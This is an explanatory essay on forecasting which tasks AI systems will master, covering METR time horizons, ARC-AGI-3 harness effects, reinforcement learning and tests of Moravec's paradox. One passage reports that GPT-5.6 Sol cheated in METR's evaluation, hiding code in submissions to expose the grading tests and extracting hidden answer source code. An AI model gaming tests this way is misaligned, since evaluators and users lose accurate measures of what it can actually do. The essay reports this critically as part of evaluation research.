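# Predicting which tasks AI systems will master: heuristics and their limits

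## What counts as mastering a task, and how AI systems learn one

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns broad milestones such as human-level AI. A narrower version predicts which individual tasks AI systems will do well next, and in what order. A student choosing a profession and a ministry drafting rules for automated medical advice both need some forecast of this kind.

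The best-known rule of thumb for forecasting which tasks AI systems will master is Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks humans find hard, such as formal reasoning, are easy for machines, while tasks humans find easy, such as perception and movement, are hard for them. Competing rules are based on whether a computer can score attempts at the task, how fast a system can repeat them, how long the task takes a person, and what data about it exist. All of these are claims about when systems will "master" a task, so whether they are right depends on what "master" means. They also depend on assumptions about how the systems learn, and the way developers train them has changed a lot since late 2024.

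### Tasks and mastery

A task is a piece of work with a stated starting point, a stated result and a way to say whether the result is good enough. "Repair this bug so that the program passes its tests" is a task, but "be a good programmer" is not. An occupation such as "accountant" is a bundle of tasks, some of which nobody has ever written down. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, treats a task as a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a complex system for days is a single long task if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in the light of the earlier ones.

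Mastery means doing a task under stated conditions at a stated success rate, quality and cost. It does not imply that anyone uses the system. A firm may keep people on a task because the law requires a licensed person, or it may give the system a task it does badly if errors do little harm. Mastering long tasks also does not amount to mastering jobs. METR warns against interpreting an eight-hour result that way because its tasks come mostly from software, suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project, and are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and is not scored automatically.

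An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. Its page gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because a system can master one two-hour task and always fail at another of similar length, a forecast about a particular task needs evidence about that task.

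Mastery also depends on the quality required. METR's tests mostly use programs to score results, and performance dropped substantially when METR instead judged the work as a whole. Tools and cost matter too, and the most widely reported test result of September 2026 depended on them.

### Two results from 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the flagship model that OpenAI began to release that month. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems, and it consists of small turn-based games without instructions: the player has to explore, infer the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the test, gives the model a best score of 62.7% under one arrangement and 99.9% under another. The games were the same. What changed was the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. (The model's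 reasoning setting differed slightly between the two best runs. With the setting at maximum in both, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.)

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public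 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

The right score to use depends on the forecast. For comparing developers, 62.7% is better, because every model is tested under the same conditions. For predicting what OpenAI's customers can get done, 99.9% is closer, because OpenAI's products retain reasoning and summarise history much as the setup behind that score does. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large jump between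 two models released a few months apart, but the test remains unsolved.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used about half as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The scores compare a player's number of moves with a human baseline, so they are not percentages of games won. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

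METR (2026) had difficulty deciding what to count as a success for GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

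| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The choice also changes the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead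 of both. For someone who wants the work done properly, a cheating attempt is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the relevant figure, despite its wide interval. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

Even without cheating, the choice of tasks affects the result. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and it concluded that a measurement has to define the population of tasks it is meant to represent. Forecasts need similar definition. "AI will do legal research by 2028" is too vague to test until someone specifies which research, how often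 the AI must be right, who judges it, which databases it can use and at what price.

### From predicting text to practising

Most of the systems in question are large language models, and developers train them in stages.

Pretraining comes first. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software feeds it an enormous body of text, has it predict each next token, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Without being told what the text is for, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the form of many tasks because these help with prediction.

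The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers adjust the model in much the same way as before, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses written by human experts or other models. This turns a predictor of text into a model that answers questions. Many developers also train the model on pairs of responses, shifting it towards the better one in each pair.

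Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a score takes the place of the example. The system attempts a problem, a verifier marks the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The verifier is whatever does the marking: a program, an answer key, another model or a person. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, describes a common version. For each problem the model produces a group of *G* attempts. Attempt *i* receives a score *R*ᵢ, and its "advantage" *A*ᵢ is that score minus the average of the group:

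*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The software makes every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. It then repeats the process with new attempts.

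If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. This kind of practice therefore works on problems that the system already solves occasionally. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measured what it took to build the Olmo 3 family of openly published models, mentions that the developers removed problems with too high a pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) for this reason. The score also covers the whole attempt, which averaged over 10,000 tokens for Olmo 3's reasoning models, without identifying which step was good.

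RL requires problems to practice on and a way to score the results. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments, software settings in which the model can act and see results, along with 85,000 prompts. Fixed rules scored the outcomes of reasoning and tool-use tasks, while another model scored responses to general requests against written criteria. DeepSeek also ran the training stages in a loop. It first trained separate specialists by RL in fields such as mathematics and programming, then had them write examples so that the final model could learn their skills by imitation, and then put that model through RL again.

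### RL's share of the effort

Training is RL-heavy when RL takes up a large part of the computation or accounts for much of the gain from one model to the next. Nobody has set a threshold, and developers rarely publish a breakdown. The best measured figure comes from Morrison and colleagues, who found that RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), or 17% of the computation used to develop Olmo 3. That total includes experiments and failed runs but excludes the generation of synthetic data. In the final runs alone, the stages specific to the larger reasoning model, including RL, used about 8% of that model's GPU-hours.

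The gap between 17% and 8% shows why the denominator matters. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up only about 10% to 23% of what OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent on computation for research and development. A "share of training" can therefore mean a share of the final run alone or of all the computation used for research and development.

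Commercial developers report higher figures, which are harder to check. DeepSeek put its budget for post-training (everything after pretraining) at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that this coding model received 20 times more RL than its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computation than pretraining. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor gives a figure of 85% for "additional training and RL", which could include further pretraining.

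The trend in RL spending is clearer than the amount. In June 2025 the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories generally still spent little on RL compared with pretraining. The next month Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, relayed xAI's statement that Grok 4 had used ten times the RL computation of Grok 3. SemiAnalysis later claimed that OpenAI's flagship models had improved for 18 months through post-training and RL alone, on a single base model. SemiAnalysis was judging a secretive company from outside, but if the claim is even roughly right, a forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have missed most of that improvement.

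RL's share will not necessarily keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best RL share for a very small model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But in the theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always keeps the largest share.

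### Three routes to a skill

An AI system can learn a task from examples in its training data. Translations between major languages, summaries, and explanations of school physics appear in huge numbers in ordinary text, and a model that predicts such text well can produce it. To forecast which tasks systems will learn this way, a forecaster needs to know what people have written down or recorded.

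A system can also practise the task against a score, through reinforcement learning (RL), as current models do with programming and competition mathematics. How much this adds is disputed. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL steadily raised the chance of success on the first try. The chance of at least one success in 16 tries stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model, which suggests that RL mainly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. The research organisation Epoch AI, writing about commercial systems, holds that more RL also enables models to do new tasks that they could not do with any amount of extra thinking time. The experiments cannot settle the dispute, because they used models far smaller than any commercial one. The dispute may matter less for forecasting than it seems to, because mastery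 includes a success rate. A system that goes from one success in 16 tries to fifteen has mastered something, whether its first success came from pretraining or from RL. Practice also depends on earlier learning from data. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush notes that better pretraining led to better results from the RL that followed.

The remaining route is transfer, in which training on other tasks improves performance on this one. SemiAnalysis cites the ability to work out where a photograph was taken, which developers could have scored but had not explicitly trained for. Data must have helped even here, since the web has many captioned photographs. Transfer is the hardest route to predict because it requires neither a large archive nor a scoring program for the task itself. It is also hard to confirm afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games so that a player cannot rely on having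 met them before, and Astra's results look like large-scale transfer. But 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could build practice games in the same style. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it came from practice.

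## Difficulty for humans as a guide: Moravec's paradox

How hard a task is for humans is the easiest evidence for a forecaster to get, since most people already have a sense of it. But it misled many early AI researchers, who naturally assumed that machines would master easy things first and hard things later. They had written programs that solved algebra problems, proved theorems and played checkers. They expected vision and common sense to follow soon because any small child has both, but machines still lacked them decades later.

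### Moravec's claim and the popular one

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, turned this disappointment into a general observation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, illustrates the point with a robot that plays chess against grandmasters. Physically moving the piece is harder than working out the winning move.

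Two years before Moravec, Marvin Minsky made a related point about introspection in *The Society of Mind*, writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Programmers can write down the conscious steps they use to solve an equation, but not how they recognise a face. This explains well why hand-written programs failed at vision. It applies less to systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to state the rules for them.

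The most widely repeated version is from Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research is that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems ...".

Moravec claimed only that perception and movement are harder to build than formal reasoning. Pinker's line makes the much broader, popular claim that any task people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. People are bad at predicting share prices, for example, so the popular claim implies that machines should be good at it. Moravec's claim implies nothing about this task, because forecasting a market is neither perception nor a formal problem with fixed rules. His claim is enough to support a prediction that AI will master bookkeeping before plumbing, but predicting that it will master medical research before hospital filing, on the grounds that research is harder, requires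 the popular claim.

### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the pattern by the age of the skills. Natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. On this account, seeing feels effortless because people are very good at it, and reasoning feels hard because people are new to it and do it badly, so a machine does not need much to match them at reasoning.

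A skill's evolutionary age alone does not explain how hard it is for computers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, points out that basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He offers a fuller explanation, which he calls speculative, that starts from the brain's hardware.

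The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. Erdil treats one firing as roughly equivalent to one step of arithmetic in an artificial network. The brain then performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the computation that goes into training an adult brain is:

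(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Little of the brain's knowledge can come directly from the genome. If each synapse holds one byte of information, the brain stores about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. (At two bits per base pair, it would be 750 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections, and humans share a significant part of it with plants, which have no nervous system. The genome has room only for a general design: the brain's architecture, the way it learns, and some basic instincts.

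It follows that evolution is a poor analogy for training a neural network. Evolution corresponds to choosing the network's design and training method, while training corresponds to what a person learns within one lifetime. Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain. If Erdil is right, most of that experience cannot be there, and people instead inherit a very good way of learning from their own.

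Erdil then asks why people still outperform AI at some tasks. Epoch attributes differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. He judges that leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computation and use far more data, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks people do better. Its algorithms are not better for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

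Evolution should have produced excellent algorithms only for old skills, because selection is slow, and only where being better at the skill helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. Communication is old, but a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop quickly.

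Erdil's argument also assumes that longer selection keeps finding better designs, which he admits is uncertain. If evolution had reached the best possible design for vision early on, the time since would have added nothing. He takes the poor performance of AI systems on some skills that evolved long ago as a reason to think otherwise, though not a decisive one.

Nobody can measure past selection directly, so Erdil proposes judging it by how much people vary, since strong selection leaves them much alike. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers far outdo everyone else, so chess looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. His rule is that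 the larger the gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training time, the earlier AI systems should master the task. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) similarly uses variation between people as a proxy when it scores occupations.

The rule can mislead for tasks that are very easy or very hard for humans. Almost every adult can play perfect noughts and crosses, so the gap between median and best is tiny, but a few lines of code can play it perfectly too. Hardly anyone can predict share prices reliably, so the gap in real skill may also be small there, but not because natural selection perfected the skill. Erdil treats variance as one signal among many and says it doesn't always work well.

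### The order Erdil derived

Erdil used these conditions and the supply of training data to list work that AI should partly or fully automate earlier than other work.

| Work | Why it should come early | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Recent skill, little direct selection, large gaps between typical and best researchers | Little high-quality data, though paid experts and synthetic data could probably make up for it |
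| Software engineering | Recent skill, no direct advantage for survival, substantial gaps between engineers, plentiful data such as the code on GitHub | None named |
| Novels, music and digital art | No older than language, plentiful data, a big gap between typical and best artists | Some work needs a human artist |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Very recent skill, which people do badly and with huge variation | Severe shortage of data, and social and legal reasons to keep a person in the post |

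Erdil placed car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later because their work demands dexterity and fine perception. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group, although they usually work in person, because he thought their jobs make no complex demands on the senses or muscles. He gave no dates and did not rank the four early groups against each other. He expected AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them.

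The order of this list depends heavily on how much data is available. Software engineering ranks where it does partly because of the code on GitHub, and the main doubt about research is a shortage of examples. Computers can also often check answers in mathematics and software, so a forecaster with no interest in evolution could have put both near the top. Even if every prediction on the list came true, that would be weak evidence that evolution explains the order.

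### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful, and he writes that nobody has ever tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. Choosing the sample is difficult because the tasks that AI researchers like to discuss come from only two of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

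| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Football interests researchers because people can play it, which shows that the skill is possible. Web search interests them because it makes people much more productive. Programmers solve thousands of tasks like measuring the brightness of an image, and nobody remarks on it. There has been almost no progress on reading undeciphered scripts, which are hard for both people and computers. The same cell of the table contains thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete", which gives strong mathematical reasons to think that no machine will ever solve every large case efficiently.

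Leaving out some tasks is enough to create the paradox. If equal numbers of tasks were easy for both humans and machines, hard for both, easy only for humans, and easy only for machines, human and machine difficulty would have a correlation of zero. Without the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation would be −1, the lowest possible value, although no task had become easier or harder.

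This seriously weakens the popular claim. A forecaster cares about tasks that AI can't do yet, such as playing football and predicting share prices. The popular claim implies that AI will master share prices first because people find them harder. The famous cases of chess and algebra don't support that, since people picked them after machines had succeeded. Moravec's narrow claim is stronger because it specifies perception, movement and formal reasoning in advance, so nobody can choose the examples afterwards to suit it.

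Narayanan disputes the narrow claim on other grounds. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed where someone has specified every rule, but they quickly go wrong in the real world. IBM's Watson, a later system, excelled in narrow demonstrations and then failed in real-world use. Reasoning about a legal case or a scientific question requires common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves list among the things that are hard for AI. Narayanan guesses that human reasoning may be new in evolutionary terms but builds on everything animal brains could already do. If so, abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that could be easy for machines.

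He suggests more ordinary limits instead. A machine can play millions of chess games and learn immediately which it won, but it can't get such quick feedback on the quality of millions of legal arguments. Medical reasoning can't get far ahead of existing medical knowledge. Neither limit depends on biology, and both also apply to people.

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research was still very much unsolved. AI has since advanced in mathematics. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) cites recent AI results on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. But a proof is either valid or invalid, so these results fit Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains. They count against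 his claim only if mathematics is representative of scientific research, and most science also needs experiments.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People used to cite Moravec's paradox to explain why it was difficult. They largely stopped around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) dramatically improved object recognition. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but the improvement had to wait until researchers used graphics processors to train the networks. Narayanan warns that robotics could see a similar jump, and that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone counting on robots to stay clumsy.

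He advises people to stop trying to predict capabilities and get better at adapting to technology that is clearly on its way. He argues that adoption is slow enough to allow this, though people often waste the time. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and policymakers should have been preparing since then, but people are only starting to pay attention now that the cars are in use. His advice may suit a legislature, but it is less helpful to a student choosing a profession or a laboratory planning its research, because both have to commit years ahead.

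### Perception and computing power

Moravec thought that perception, such as vision, was hard for machines because it takes an enormous amount of computation, and he tried to estimate how much.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina. It sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, in effect detecting an edge or a movement there, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

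1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. That is the bottom of the range Erdil reached by counting synapses, although instructions and synapse firings are not quite the same unit.

*Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's account of his own forecasts, says that the computers roboticists used in the 1970s and 1980s ran about a million instructions a second, a thousandth of what the retina alone would need. That was enough for algebra but not for vision. Moravec plotted the falling cost of computing and predicted that a $10,000 computer would match the whole brain, which he then estimated at 10 trillion operations a second, by about 2020 or 2030. He reports that robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving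 long distances fast once their computers became more powerful in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) states as a general rule that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

So Moravec's phrase "difficult or impossible" described the machines of 1988, and he expected later ones to acquire perception. Narayanan blames the long wait for computer vision on the lack of graphics processors, which is close to what Moravec would have said. The breakthrough of 2012 refutes the view that machines would always see badly, but Moravec didn't hold that view.

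But this defence makes the paradox a description of one period, when computers were fast enough for algebra but too slow for vision, rather than a lasting rule about which tasks are hard for machines. If perception was limited by computing power, the useful questions are how much computation a task needs and when that much will be affordable. Human difficulty is then only a rough clue to the first.

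Computing power doesn't explain everything either. In a published debate with Moravec, Robin Hanson objected that there is no particular reason to expect AI's abilities in a field limited by knowledge to keep pace with the available computing power (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). One of Moravec's own projections fell short in a similar way. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) says that the near-term projections in *Mind Children* had held up well with one big exception, the household robot. Several small firms had built robots that followed prearranged paths, and Moravec had hoped these would lead to machines that perceived their surroundings and roamed freely, but the first models attracted no customers and the firms failed.

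### One hundred puzzles

Narayanan's complaint that nobody has tested the paradox is now partly out of date. Several 2026 studies compare which tasks are difficult for people and for models, though none uses a fair sample of all tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested people and AI models on five types of small puzzle. Players had to make 24 from four numbers, find the shortest path through a maze, place rooks on a board so that none could attack another, find a Minesweeper square that must be safe or must hold a mine, or make one legal entry in a sudoku. The main part of the experiment had 20 puzzles of each type, and the researchers kept data from 104 people who attempted all 100. Across this part and a separate one with altered versions of the puzzles, they recruited 658 people and kept data from 521. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered each puzzle 100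 times under each of several settings.

People solved 90.5% of the puzzles they attempted and the models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time, so success rates could not separate hard puzzles from easy ones. Wang and colleagues instead measured effort, using the median time to a correct answer for people and the median number of reasoning tokens (the text a model generates before answering) for models.

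Within a family of puzzles, those that took people more effort generally took models more effort too. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. When the study pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models was negative, at −0.51 to −0.32, while the correlation between models rose to 0.76 to 0.88.

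An invented example with six puzzles shows how both results can hold at once.

| Puzzle | Time for people (seconds) | Reasoning tokens for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic A | 40 | 100 |
| Arithmetic B | 50 | 200 |
| Arithmetic C | 60 | 300 |
| Maze A | 10 | 700 |
| Maze B | 20 | 800 |
| Maze C | 30 | 900 |

Within each family, arithmetic puzzles and mazes, the puzzles that take people longer also take the model longer, with a correlation of 1. Across all six puzzles the correlation is about −0.72, because people spend longer on every arithmetic puzzle than on any maze, while the model spends longer on every maze than on any arithmetic puzzle. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The real data have the same structure. Arithmetic was on average the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average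 for people.

The negative figure doesn't confirm the popular claim, because it rests on only five families of puzzles and the reversal comes mainly from two of them. A study with five other puzzles could easily get a positive number. The models also received every puzzle as an image. Following a path through a picture of a maze is partly a perceptual task, whereas an arithmetic puzzle only requires reading four numbers, so the result may have more to do with Moravec's narrow claim than with the popular one. People and models could solve nearly all the puzzles, so the study is about effort on tasks that the models have already mastered and doesn't directly show which tasks they will master next.

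Agreement within families also varies more than the averages suggest. For the rook puzzles, the correlation between people and each model was between 0.77 and 0.86. For GPT-5.6 Sol on sudoku it was only 0.17, and with 20 puzzles in a family, the uncertainty range includes zero.

### Tests with other tasks

Other tasks produce a different pattern. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, six kinds of cognitive test designed for children. Across the six, difficulty for models correlated positively with difficulty for people, and the correlation tended to be higher for larger and better models. It stayed well below the correlation between two random halves of the human participants, mainly because the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation (imagining how an object would look if turned).

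Within each of the six tests, the correlations were mostly positive but small. People did relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. People did better at rotation in two dimensions than in three, while the models did better in three. These results are nearly the reverse of those in the puzzle study, which showed strong agreement within families and disagreement between them. Whether difficulty for humans and models correlates positively or negatively across kinds of task evidently depends on which kinds a study includes, as one would expect from Narayanan's table.

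*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) looked at one kind of task, judging physical events in videos. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.38, so human difficulty accounts for only about 14% of the variation in model difficulty (the square of 0.38). On the videos that people found hardest, the models scored 19.8 percentage points higher than people. That gap is not strong evidence of model skill, because the videos were chosen because people did badly on them, and V-JEPA2, one of the models, scored close to chance there. Some of the videos probably misled people in a way that did not affect the models.

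### Easy tasks that agents fail

Work on a computer is closer to what most forecasters care about. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 office and professional tasks for an AI agent to do on a desktop computer. One task, submitting an expenses claim, involves collecting receipts from an email account, checking them against bank records and filling in an old-fashioned web form. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since the tests in June 2026, so the pattern of successes and failures is more useful than the overall score, which is already dated.

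Two annotators timed each task. The benchmark counts a task as easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. It rates difficulty for agents by averaging the partial scores of five models, and counts a task as hard if the average is below 0.3 and easy if it is above 0.7. These cut-offs are arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges.

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
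|---|---|
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |

Tasks that are harder for people are more often hard for agents, which is the opposite of the popular claim. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and another 44.4% were of medium difficulty. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the group is small. Around 70% of all the tasks take more than an hour, and 11.1% of the group can't be more than about three tasks.

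Some of the agent's failures are failures of perception and timing, and they look like examples of Moravec's narrow claim. In one booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button, and clicks where it was in the screenshot, after the button has moved. In other tasks, the agent has to check an edited image or video, which a person does at a glance.

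The test's setup is part of the cause, though. Agents saw the screen only in separate screenshots, and the software added a three-second pause after each action. A person who saw only screenshots would miss the button too. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, connecting the model to the task differently could remove some of the difficulty without changing the model.

### Theory of mind

Social understanding is another old human skill, and small children learn much of it without teaching. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want, feel or perceive. Their benchmark, *CogToM*, has 8,513 written multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 types of psychological test. They used agreement, the share of questions on which two trained annotators chose the same answer, as a proxy for human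 difficulty.

For most of the 46 tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. In all the exceptions, the models scored lower than that rate. On one group of tasks, people agreed over 90% of the time, but the models averaged only 30% to 80%. The models did worst on tasks about what another person can see from where they are standing. People agreed on every answer, while the models scored below 30%, about the same as guessing between four options.

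Tong and colleagues also arranged some tasks in the order in which children learn them. The scores of one older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, almost reversed that order. It scored 5% on the task that children master first, which asks whether someone else can like a food that the child dislikes, and 71% on the last, which is about hidden emotions. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on a simpler task that asks whether a person who has seen something knows about it. Tong and colleagues interpret these results as Moravec's paradox inside language models. They suggest that models learn emotional language from huge amounts of text, without a child's foundation in perception.

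There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Agreement between annotators measures how clear a question is as much as how hard it is. The averages include models from 2023, and the instructions required every model to answer directly, which may have discouraged the step-by-step reasoning that helps with spatial problems. One of the perspective tasks consists of five hand-written examples with the nouns swapped by a script, so a model that misunderstands one example will get many items wrong in the same way. Testing perception with written descriptions is also odd, because a child who says what someone else can see is looking at the scene, while the model has to reconstruct it from sentences. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this loss of realism.

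### Using human difficulty in a forecast

Human difficulty is useful once a forecaster has some evidence about the kind of task in question. If an AI system already makes legal entries in small sudokus with little effort, it is reasonable to guess that the puzzles that take people longer will also take the system longer. Similarly, an agent that can handle expenses claims that take a person half an hour will probably fail more often on claims that take three hours. The correlations range from barely positive for the children's tests to around 0.7 for the puzzles, so this tendency is not a reliable way to rank individual tasks.

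Human difficulty is of very little use for predicting which kinds of task AI systems will master first. The correlation was negative for the five puzzle families and positive for the six children's tests, and neither set represents the work people do. An accountant may find a tax return harder than closing a pop-up, but that is no reason to expect an AI system to do either one first. In the 2026 tests, AI systems repeatedly had trouble with space, timing and viewpoint, as in mazes, mental rotation, moving buttons and working out what someone else can see. A forecaster can reasonably lower the odds of success on tasks that depend on these, as Moravec would have, but object recognition improved quickly after 2012, so these weaknesses may not last. Erdil's more specific rule remains open, because none of these studies measured the gap between ordinary people and the best performers.

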